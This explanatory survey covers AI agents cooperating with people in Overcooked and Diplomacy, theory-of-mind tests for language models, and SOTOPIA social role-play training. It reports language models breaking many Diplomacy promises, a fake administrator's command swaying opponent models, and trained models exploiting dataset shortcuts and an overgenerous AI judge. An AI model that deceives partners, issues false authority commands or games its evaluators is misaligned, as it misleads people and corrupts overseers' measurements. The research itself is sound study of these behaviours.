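Carroll and colleagues had found a similar failure two years earlier in a game with no competition. In their simplified version of the video game Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it on a plate, and both get the same reward. They trained some agents with copies of themselves or with a changing population of other agents. They trained another agent with a partner that had learned to imitate people from records of only about 16 human pairs for each of five kitchens.

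The self-play agents worked very well with copies of themselves. But in one kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and would stand waiting for its soup while a human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as if everyone would circulate in one direction, and kept bumping into a human partner until the person gave way. The agent trained with the imitation partner used both pots and could either lead or follow.

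In a study with 60 people, the agent trained with a human model scored significantly higher than either alternative. It did better in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the better alternative in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than with a simulated human, which Carroll and colleagues attribute partly to people adapting to the self-play agents' habits.

### Keeping an agent close to human play

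Imitating human games gives an agent the right conventions, but the imitator is usually weaker than the people it learned from. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined imitation with search in a method called piKL. Each player i chooses a policy πᵢ, a set of probabilities over its possible actions, to maximise

Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

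The first term is the player's expected reward, given the other players' policies π₋ᵢ. The second is a penalty for departing from τᵢ, a policy trained to imitate people. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all actions a of πᵢ(a) · ln(πᵢ(a)/τᵢ(a)). D is zero when the two policies agree and grows quickly when the agent often chooses actions people rarely choose. The weight λ scales the penalty, from zero, where the agent ignores how people play, to very large values, where it just imitates them.

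If the other players' policies are fixed, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's expected reward. For example, people might choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10%, even though B is worth 0.05 more. With λ at 0.1, the agent chooses B about 15% of the time. With λ at 0.01, it chooses B 94% of the time. With a large λ, the agent therefore departs from human habits only when it gains a lot.

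Jacob and colleagues tested how well piKL predicted human orders in 226 no-press games. With λ at 0.1, it predicted orders about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitation agents. With λ at 0.001, it was stronger and more human-like than search without the penalty. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders. The human-start agent predicted 37.8%, so starting from human data had not kept it close to human play.

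### Diplodocus in a tournament with people

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the penalty during self-play as well as in the final search. Their agent, Diplodocus, models other players as a mixture of types with different values of λ, some close to ordinary human play and some closer to pure reward-seeking. It uses a low λ for its own orders, so it can predict human behaviour from the others without copying their mistakes.

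The team ran a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one anonymous agent, and each of the four agents played 50 games. BRBot was trained to play as well as possible against a model that imitates people. Diplodocus-High had a higher minimum λ in training than Diplodocus-Low, which kept it closer to human play. The ranks are based on Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of the opposition, and cover the 43 participants who played at least five games.

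| Agent | Partners in training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Copies held close to human play | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Copies held less close to human play | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Model imitating people | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Unrestricted copies | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The margins are standard errors. Diplodocus-High beat DORA by 14 points, almost three times the standard error of the difference. Its 4-point lead over BRBot could easily be chance, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best people. Most of the measurable benefit came simply from including human-like partners in training. In games among artificial agents, however, Diplodocus beat BRBot by about ten points.

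Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. One noted that DORA, playing as Turkey, kept expecting Russia not to attack and didn't seem to account for people being vindictive. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while another called it very weak.

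### Cicero adds conversation

Meta's next agent, Cicero, played the full game, including talking with other players. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues described it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). They had records of 125,261 online games. About 40,000 of these included dialogue, with 12.9 million messages in total.

Cicero predicts what each player will do, using a model of human play that takes into account the board and the conversations. A version of piKL then adjusts these predictions toward orders that would benefit each player, and chooses Cicero's own orders. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes messages to fit the plan, and filters reject messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or reveal too much. Experts judged 93% of the unfiltered messages consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a language model given neither the plan nor the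 board.

Conversation could change Cicero's orders. In one position, Cicero played France and proposed ending a fight with England. If England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England's fleet would withdraw, and pulled back its own. If England replied that it couldn't trust France, Cicero predicted about a 90% chance of an attack and kept its armies on the coast.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8%, more than twice the 12.4% average of its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. No player indicated in messages during the games that they thought they were playing an AI, though one mentioned a suspicion afterwards.

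These results established that Cicero was a strong player in fast games, but not that it negotiated well, because Diplodocus had averaged about the same score without exchanging messages. The two agents faced different people under different rules, so comparing their scores can't measure the effect of conversation.

### Did Cicero win by talking?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate Cicero's strategy from its communication. They first ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, in which four were silent and three could send messages. Depending on the game, those three used ordinary language, sent only messages about moves, or sent random messages from old games. The best form of communication gained 0.2 supply centres over random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

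This is good evidence that the copies didn't need to talk to each other, but weaker evidence about Cicero's games with people. Copies have the same model of how players behave, so they can predict each other's moves fairly well without talking.

Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore also ran 24 games in which two to four people played and copies of Cicero filled the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if every player had been equally good. Cicero also averaged more supply centres than people did with each of the seven powers, which is better evidence of its strength.

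To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's planned orders before every negotiation. They counted a success when someone suggested a move that wasn't in the recipient's plan and the recipient then made it. People and Cicero both made such suggestions in about 8% of their messages. People persuaded other people in 21.1% of attempts, while Cicero persuaded people in 10.9%. People persuaded Cicero in only 8.6% of attempts.

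Cicero may have persuaded people less partly because they knew that some of their opponents were bots. By the end of a game, they could usually tell which. They suspected lies in 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of messages from people, although Cicero broke fewer detected commitments. The same messages might have worked better in the 2022 league, where people didn't know about Cicero.

The evidence on deception is weaker. According to the automatic detector, people broke commitments to each other in 1.5% of messages and Cicero broke commitments to people in 0.76%, but only about half of the cases it flagged were real. Players marked 273 of their messages to Cicero and 45 of their messages to other people as lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6%, but they divide both counts by all the messages people sent. As shares of the messages sent to each kind of recipient,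 they are about 5.3% and 2.0%, so people still lied to Cicero more often, but by a factor of less than three instead of about six.

Cicero's relative honesty also reflects its design. It based its messages to another player on the orders it planned to give, so its record shows how it tended to behave but not whether a similar system could learn to lie well. Games with hidden roles, where some players have to lie to win, test that ability more directly.

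Cicero had some social ability, since predicting what people will do from the board and their messages is part of theory of mind. But it related conversation only to the current turn's orders and did not model how a message might affect a relationship later in the game. Good human players build alliances over many turns, and Cicero's victories are little evidence that it could do this.

### Diplomacy with general language models

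Cicero needed human games and a purpose-built planner, but by 2025 researchers could have general language models play the full game with no Diplomacy training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced a scaffold that describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and lets models exchange messages. Each tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, followed closely by Kimi-K2, and larger models generally did better.

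Models often ordered their units to stay where they were, so the researchers wrote increasingly aggressive prompts to discourage this. With the most aggressive prompt, Devstral-Small won 9 of 10 games as France, compared with 3 of 10 before. A low score with plain instructions may therefore reflect poor prompting more than a lack of strategic ability. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) tests basic skill separately by having a model play against passive powers, without negotiation, before it plays other agents.

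Duffy and colleagues also compared o3 and Kimi-K2 with and without conversation. o3 led by 3.1 points on the benchmark's own scale without conversation but by only 0.65 with it, a lead that could be due to chance. They suggest that o3 formed good relationships and was then reluctant to attack its friends. If so, a model's social behaviour can lower its score even when other players like it.

The researchers tracked promises made by four models, which broke between 35% and 51% of them. These figures probably overstate deception, because the method counted a failure to act as a broken promise. Models in the benchmark gave invalid orders 6–14% of the time, so some may have tried to help and failed. Promises of support, which require an exactly matching order, were among those the four models broke most often.

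In another experiment, a model had to win over opponents who all considered it an enemy and were all controlled by Mistral-Small, another small model. A fake administrator's command worked about as often as the best ordinary strategy and improved relationships more than twice as much. Appeals to reason, empathy and fairness had little effect. Few people would obey such a command, so success against these opponents is a poor measure of how well a model can persuade humans.

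*DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned a language model for no-press Diplomacy, which is played without conversation, and reports an average score of 23.0% for one copy against six opponents. It also compared the model with a range of earlier agents, including Cicero, without the equilibrium search those agents normally use. A separate test restored the search for Cicero.

### Choosing partners for training and testing

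The Diplomacy and Overcooked results favour training an agent with human-like partners if it will have to cooperate with people. The model of human behaviour needn't be very good, as the small Overcooked data set shows. But it has to keep influencing training, because the agent that started from human play drifted away from it once self-play took over. A language model learns many human conventions from its pretraining text. It could drift away from them too if developers then train it in conversation with copies of itself, though these experiments didn't test that.

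When records of human play are scarce, developers can train agents with varied partners instead. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained agents with partners that followed different conventions, and tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained with the full method beat the average score people achieved with an expert human partner. The convention found by ordinary self-play best matched human behaviour in only half of the situations where conventions differed.

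Carroll and colleagues had suggested that practice in many kitchens might also force self-play agents to learn more general habits. In November 2026, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* combined varied partners with varied kitchens. In tests that included games with 73 people, agents trained this way coordinated better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with earlier methods. This weakens the case that an agent must learn from human data, at least in a small game where a varied set of partners can cover most of what people do.

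An agent's score with copies of itself barely predicts how it will do with unfamiliar players. Pairing agents from separate training runs is an easy first check, and would have exposed DORA's problem without human players. Agents that pass it still need to play with people, who adapt in ways that simulated partners usually don't.

A team's score may not show who is adapting. In the Overcooked study in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people paired with a reinforcement-learning agent gradually made more of the deliveries and left more of the onion-carrying to the agent, but the number of dishes they served together didn't noticeably change.

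## Tests of reasoning about what others believe

An agent trained on thousands of human Diplomacy games may predict a rival's orders without working out what the rival believes. Psychologists test whether children can work out what others believe by telling them short stories in which a character believes something false. Researchers now give similar stories to language models. Good models answer most questions about the classic stories correctly, but researchers disagree about what that shows.

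### The cat in the basket

In one such story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work. John comes home, not knowing what happened. Where will he look for the cat?

The right answer is the basket. A child who says "the box" is answering from their own knowledge. To say "the basket", a child has to keep John's outdated picture of the room separate from the real room and use it to predict what he will do. Psychologists take this as evidence that the child understands that people act on their beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. John's belief has to be false because, if it were true, a child could answer correctly just by saying where the cat was. Children develop this ability between about four and six years old, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

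Another version uses a misleading label. Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", can't see inside and reads the label, so she should believe it contains chocolate. Testers can also ask about beliefs about other people's beliefs. "Where does John think the cat is?" is a first-order question, "Where does Mark think John thinks it is?" is second-order, and some tests go up to the fourth order.

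### Kosinski's result and Ullman's changes

In February 2023, Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that GPT-3.5 passed such tests. In the cat story, it gave "basket" a probability of 98%. In the first version of *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), Kosinski concluded that the model did about as well as nine-year-olds. He suggested that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of pretraining. Human writing is full of people who hold different beliefs, so a model that tracks those beliefs can predict the text better.

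Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied the same month with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023), which changed the stories so that the usual answer was wrong. When the bag was made of transparent plastic, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. The figure was 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 97% when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn. It was 87% even when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. In the cat story, GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket, although he had moved it to the box.

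GPT-3.5 unexpectedly answered one variation correctly. In this version, Sam is delighted to find the transparent bag, and the model is asked what she loves eating. It favoured popcorn, the right answer, by 58% to 36%. Ullman first reported a failure here too, but then traced it to an extra space in the prompt. The result of a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model has or lacks an ability.

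Ullman argued that a few failures like these should count for more than many successes. Suppose a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly but fails on 213 × 261. It has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply, even though its average score is 99%. Ullman also argued that the tests can be valid for children without being valid for language models, which have read far more text and may reach the same answers by a different process.

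Kosinski then made the test harder, with 40 tasks that each had one false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character's belief was true, and a reversed copy of all four. For example, in one of the true-belief stories, Sam opened the bag and looked inside. To pass a task, a model had to answer all 16 prompts correctly. A model that guessed between two words each time would pass once in 65,536 attempts. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about the level of six-year-olds in earlier studies. GPT-3.5 passed 20%, and older models passed none.

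In 2024, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did poorly at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it. Follow-up tests suggested that GPT-4 had made the right inference but avoided committing to an answer.

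### What the transparent container tests

Ullman interprets the model's answers to the changed stories as pattern matching. In his view, the model has seen many stories about misleading labels and completes the familiar story whatever the new one says. Another interpretation is that the changed stories test more than an understanding of beliefs. To know what Sam believes, the model must also infer that people can see through transparent plastic, that someone reading a label looks at the bag, and that they recognise what they see. A model could understand beliefs and still fail to make one of these inferences.

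Pi, Vadaparty, Bergen and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested these steps by spelling them out one at a time. GPT-4 answered about 20% of the transparent-container questions correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. Adding that anyone could see inside the container made no difference, so the errors probably weren't caused by ignorance of what "transparent" means. The score rose to 40% when the text added that the character looked at the container, and to 90% when it added that she looked at it and recognised what was inside. GPT-4 scored only 27% when she recognised what the label said and 56% when she "visualized" the contents, so the extra words and the mention of her mind don't fully explain the improvement.

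Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 does more than match patterns but lacks robust, human-like theory of mind. However, the missing step involves theory of mind as well as physical common sense, because it requires understanding that people come to know what they see. Ullman notes that young children have this understanding. The wording that worked also comes close to stating the character's belief, which leaves the model little to infer.

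Evidence from inside a model also supports a view between the two readings. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, studied the attention heads of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. One group of these heads tracks whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The heads behave similarly when the representation is an out-of-date photograph, which involves no mind, and in tasks that don't use natural language. The model therefore seems to have a general method that works on new material and is not specific to beliefs. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether it also has a mechanism specific to beliefs.

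Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend ruling out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, one by one, as researchers do in studies of animals.

### Stating a belief and using it

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covered 58 papers and found that most work on theory of mind in machines had focused on false-belief tests. Many of these tests ask the model to state what someone believes. In ordinary life, people mostly use their understanding of what someone believes to predict or judge that person's actions, often without anyone mentioning beliefs.

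In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested both abilities with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The first question is whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould. The second is whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould. The model is then told that she paid, and the third question is whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the percentage of right answers for selected models.

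| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-5 almost always recognised that Mary didn't know about the mould, yet it usually judged behaviour like hers unreasonable. The model judges Mary by what the reader knows, which resembles the mistake a child makes in saying that John will look in the box.

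Some of the gap between awareness and judgment scores may come from SimpleToM's design. Every main character is unaware of the problem, so the right answer to the awareness question is always no, and the right answer to the judgment question is always that the behaviour was reasonable. A model that tends to answer negatively would do well on awareness and badly on judgment. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, scored 91.8% on awareness while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%, so a high awareness score doesn't require much ability. But a tendency to answer negatively can't explain the weak results on behaviour, where the model chooses between two actions.

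When reminded of its own answer to the first question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment. It could evidently use the belief once the prompt drew attention to it. GPT-4o also improved, but reached only 42.2% on judgment. Telling the models to think step by step was less effective. In one story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying it. GPT-4o discussed what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, but its reasoning left out the fact that the neighbour had no reason to suspect one.

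Gu and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5, from August 2025, so their results can't show whether the gap remains in the much stronger models of late 2026. The earlier trend is not a reliable guide either, since GPT-5 did worse on behaviour and judgment than o1-preview, which OpenAI had released about a year before.

### Describing a partner and adapting to one

SimpleToM's questions are only about other people's actions. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, argue that tests should also examine what the model itself does. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent's behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond well to that behaviour. We can usually assume that a person who predicts a partner's next move will use the prediction, but a language model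 may not.

Their main example is 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. They measure adaptation by the average regret per round,

(1/T) · Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

where T is the number of rounds, rₜ is the model's reward in round t and r*ₜ is the reward of the best possible strategy. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent that always plays Rock, a player who always chooses Paper has a regret of 0, while one who chooses the three moves equally often has a regret of 1. Riemer and colleagues also asked each model to predict the opponent's moves, and calculated what its regret would have been if it had acted on the predictions. For comparison, they included a simple program that learns from the rewards and counts the opponent's past moves.

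| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it followed them | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

The two older models predicted the opponent well but mostly did not act on their predictions. Llama-3 70B did better, but even when the prompt included the opponent's actual next move, its regret was 0.24, three times the program's. The last model in the table, a smaller one trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, played almost perfectly although it often predicted the opponent wrongly when asked. Against opponents that reacted to its moves, it beat the program in a coordination game, but its regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors rose to 0.91, compared with 0.22 for the program.

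In Rock, Paper, Scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move a third of the time, which never loses on average. Riemer and colleagues argue that this makes sense when every player is a well-designed AI. But people and weaker systems play imperfectly, and an agent that treats them all as perfect opponents gives up much of what it could gain with them.

The experiment clearly shows that a model can predict what its partner will do without acting on that prediction. It is weaker evidence that the older models had literal theory of mind. To predict Rock after fifty Rocks, a model only has to continue a repetitive text, which it learns to do in pretraining. Riemer and colleagues favour tests where a model acts with a partner and makes separate predictions about them, for example in the cooperative card game Hanabi.

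### Reinforcement learning on belief questions

Belief questions have known answers, so developers can use them for reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward. Two studies tried this in 2025 and reached different conclusions about whether the skill carried over to new tests.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on combinations of three datasets. Hi-ToM consists of template stories in which characters enter and leave rooms and move objects. In FANToM, people join and leave a conversation and so miss parts of it. ExploreToM uses a search program to build stories that models find hard. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. The table gives the model's accuracy before training, when told to reason step by step, and after training on all three datasets.

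| Test | Format used in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANToM, two-choice questions | Yes | 27.0% | 92.0% |
| Hi-ToM | Yes, except fourth-order | 44.4% | 81.2% |
| ExploreToM | Yes | 57.5% | 81.1% |
| FANToM, list questions | No | 43.0% | 41.8% |
| OpenToM | No | 59.2% | 59.4% |

The list questions used the same kind of conversations as the two-choice questions, but the model had to name everyone who knew a certain fact. A model that had learned to track who knew what should have improved on both. The model also did not improve on OpenToM, a set of longer stories about moved objects.

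Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 questions from Hi-ToM and ExploreToM. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 54.7% to 74.0% on ToMi, a set of stories about moved objects that it hadn't trained on. Supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions produced a higher score, 80.9%, but it almost destroyed the models' ability to do school mathematics, which reinforcement learning left intact.

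Lu and colleagues doubted that the smaller models were tracking beliefs. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 23.8% to 85.8% on fourth-order questions, which people also find hard. The 1.5-billion-parameter model nearly doubled its Hi-ToM score, but its answers became 88% shorter and showed little reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter version built for long texts, however, produced useful reasoning. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 77.3% when the researchers gave it this reasoning with the conclusions removed.

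### Learning a regularity in the stories

In Sarangi and Salam's study, training made the hardest Hi-ToM questions the easiest. Before training, the model answered 65.8% of first-order questions and 34.2% of fourth-order questions correctly. After training on the first three orders, it answered 73.3% and 94.2% correctly. Nested beliefs should get harder to follow with each level, so the model had probably found a way to answer without following them.

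*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) identified a likely shortcut for answering questions in Hi-ToM. The answer is nearly always where the object was when the first person named in the question left the room. Following this rule alone is enough to answer 95% of all questions correctly, and 99% of third- and fourth-order questions.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara see an orange in a crate. Ann leaves, and then Ben moves the orange to a drawer. Where does Ann think Ben thinks Cara thinks the orange is? The rule correctly gives the crate, even though it doesn't depend on what Ben or Cara saw. Now suppose that Ben leaves first, Cara moves the orange to the drawer while Ann watches, and then Ann leaves. Ann knows that Ben missed the move, so the right answer is still the crate, but the rule gives the drawer. If the training stories rarely include cases like the second, reinforcement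 learning rewards the rule almost as often as it rewards belief tracking, and the rule is much easier to learn.

Zhong and colleagues looked for such rules in eight datasets by asking a language model to suggest them and testing each suggestion on the data. They also checked whether superficial features, such as the length of an answer, predicted which answer was correct. Hi-ToM, FANToM, ExploreToM and ToMi failed these checks. This helps reconcile the two studies from 2025. Both trained models only on datasets that failed, and the transfer that Lu and colleagues found was to ToMi, which also failed. The gains disappeared on OpenToM, which passed.

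Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on OpenToM, raising its accuracy there from 46.4% to 89.1% with reinforcement learning and to 83.1% with supervised fine-tuning. When they trained it only on first-order questions, its accuracy on second-order questions rose from 45.7% to 74.3% with reinforcement learning and to 65.3% with fine-tuning. They also changed a few words in the stories to reverse the right answer, for instance replacing "like" with "dislike". Accuracy fell by 8 points after reinforcement learning and by 17 after fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning had made the model more sensitive to the details that matter than fine-tuning had.

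These gains depended on letting the model reason before answering. When trained with reinforcement learning but without written reasoning, it scored 78.7% on OpenToM, lower than with fine-tuning.

The evidence for transfer to other datasets is weaker. After reinforcement learning on OpenToM, accuracy on ExploreToM rose from 62.0% to 71.0%, but ExploreToM also has shortcuts. On ToMATO, a set of conversations that passed the checks, accuracy rose only from 67.5% to 70.4%, and fine-tuning lowered it to 56.8%.

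## SOTOPIA and other role-played social tasks

A model can correctly answer questions about what a seller believes and still bargain badly with that seller. To test bargaining directly, researchers have models play characters who want something from each other. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known test of this kind, and several groups have since used its scores to train models.

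### How an episode works

SOTOPIA has 40 characters and 90 scenarios, which GPT-4 generated and the researchers checked by hand. Each character has an occupation, a personality, a way of making decisions and a secret. Friends, relatives and romantic partners can see everything in each other's profiles except their secrets, while strangers see nothing. Each character also has a goal that the other character can't see.

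The players, who can be models or people, take turns. On each turn, a player can speak, gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave. The episode ends when someone leaves or after 20 turns. GPT-4 then reads the conversation and scores each character on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge considers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the character achieved its goal |
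| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned anything new and important |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship got better or worse |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Whether it gave away private information |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke norms or laws |

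The overall score is the mean of the seven, so it can range from about −4.3 to 5.7.

### Selling a phone

In one scenario, a seller advertises a new Samsung phone for $650 and has a private target of $610. The buyer's target is $454. Each gets a bonus for beating their target and a penalty for missing it by a lot. The targets are $156 apart, so no price can meet both.

When GPT-4 played the buyer, it sometimes opened by offering exactly its target price of $454, so any concession took it above the target. One human buyer first objected to paying nearly the shop price without a warranty. The seller came down to $620 and volunteered that this was slightly above its target. The buyer then offered $400, arguing that the phone might not be new or might have been modified. People who started this low often paid less than $454.

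Suppose a buyer gets the phone for $440 after a polite conversation. A judge might give 9 for the goal, 9 for believability, 3 for knowledge, 1 for material benefit and 0 for the rest, for an overall score of 3.1. A buyer who talked just as well but left without a phone might get 0 for both the goal and material benefit, and would still score 1.7. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of whether a character got what it wanted, and goal completion is usually more informative.

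### GPT-4 as judge and as player

Zhou and colleagues had human raters score about 200 episodes and compared their scores with GPT-4's. When models played the characters, the correlation was 0.71 for goal completion, 0.62 for material benefit and 0.56 for relationship. It was only 0.33 for social rules and 0.22 for secrets, where GPT-4's scores were often too high. When people played the characters, the correlation was 0.78 for goal completion but 0.27 for believability and 0.19 for knowledge.

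A high correlation means that the judge and the raters put conversations in a similar order. The judge can still score all of them too high, and GPT-4 usually erred in that direction. It gave the open model Llama-2 an average of 8.1 for believability, for example, while human raters gave it 4.3. (The two averages cover slightly different sets of partners.)

Zhou and colleagues also had people play 20 hard tasks with GPT-4 and with each other, without knowing which kind of partner they had. GPT-4 scored the conversations. For goal completion, it gave itself an average of 4.85 when playing with people, and gave people 5.95 when playing with GPT-4 and 6.15 with each other. People used about 17 words per turn, compared with GPT-4's 46. These results date from 2023, and the choice of tasks favoured people, because the researchers had picked the ones that were hardest for GPT-4.

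Scores also depend on the partner. In one episode, GPT-4 had to find out whether it and Llama-2 had a friend in common. Llama-2 kept ignoring the question, so both failed.

### Imitating good conversations

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used the judge's scores to select training examples. The researchers first trained Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to imitate conversations between two copies of GPT-4 that had scored highly for goal completion. The model then talked with copies of itself and trained on its own highest-scoring conversations, which they call self-reinforcement. Both steps used supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4 wrote the training scenarios, supplied the expert examples and chose which conversations to keep.

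With GPT-3.5 as the partner, the untrained model scored 5.07 for goal completion across all 90 scenarios. Most of the improvement came from imitation, which alone raised the score to 7.27. Self-reinforcement alone raised it to 5.83, and the two together raised it to 7.62, the same score as GPT-4.

Human raters found a larger remaining gap between the trained model and GPT-4 than the judge did. On the hard tasks, the judge scored the trained model 5.71 and GPT-4 5.89, while the human raters scored them 4.29 and 5.25. The judge had overrated the trained model by 1.42 points and GPT-4 by 0.64.

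Selection can produce this effect even if the judge is right on average. A conversation may score highly because it is good or because it has a feature the judge overvalues. Keeping the highest-scoring conversations selects for both, and a model trained on them learns to reproduce both. The training still helped, since human raters scored the trained model about two points higher than the untrained one on both believability and relationship.

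### Rewarding single utterances

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, used reinforcement learning instead. A score for a whole conversation doesn't reveal which remarks earned it, so they had GPT-4o read each finished conversation and rate every utterance's contribution. The reward for an utterance is

r = G × a

where G is the score for the whole conversation and a, between 0 and 1, is the utterance's contribution. If a conversation scores 8, an utterance with a contribution of 0.5 gets 4.

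GPT-4o does this for goal completion, relationship and knowledge, and the researchers rescale and average the three rewards. They then train a reward model to predict the average from the conversation up to that point, and use its predictions during reinforcement learning.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, with a partner trained to imitate GPT-4o. On the hard tasks, a model trained only by imitation scored 6.76 for goal completion. Giving every utterance the full score for its conversation lowered this to 5.61, while the full method raised it to 7.81. In the full method, GPT-4o rated each utterance with access to the whole conversation. When it rated utterances from the preceding text alone, the trained model scored 6.69, no better than imitation.

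With GPT-4o as the partner, the trained model scored 7.17 on the hard tasks, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o. Across all 90 scenarios, it scored 8.31, slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 8.42. Yu and colleagues also cite a score of 7.50 on the hard tasks for the method in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025), but that model reasons before speaking and uses more than 640 tokens per utterance.

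The table compares the judge's scores for goal completion on hard tasks with those of human raters.

| Player | Partner | Judge | Human raters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B, SOTOPIA-π | GPT-3.5 | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SOTOPIA-π | Imitation model | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, utterance rewards for the goal only | Imitation model | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 |
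| Qwen2.5-7B, full SOTOPIA-RL | Imitation model | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 |

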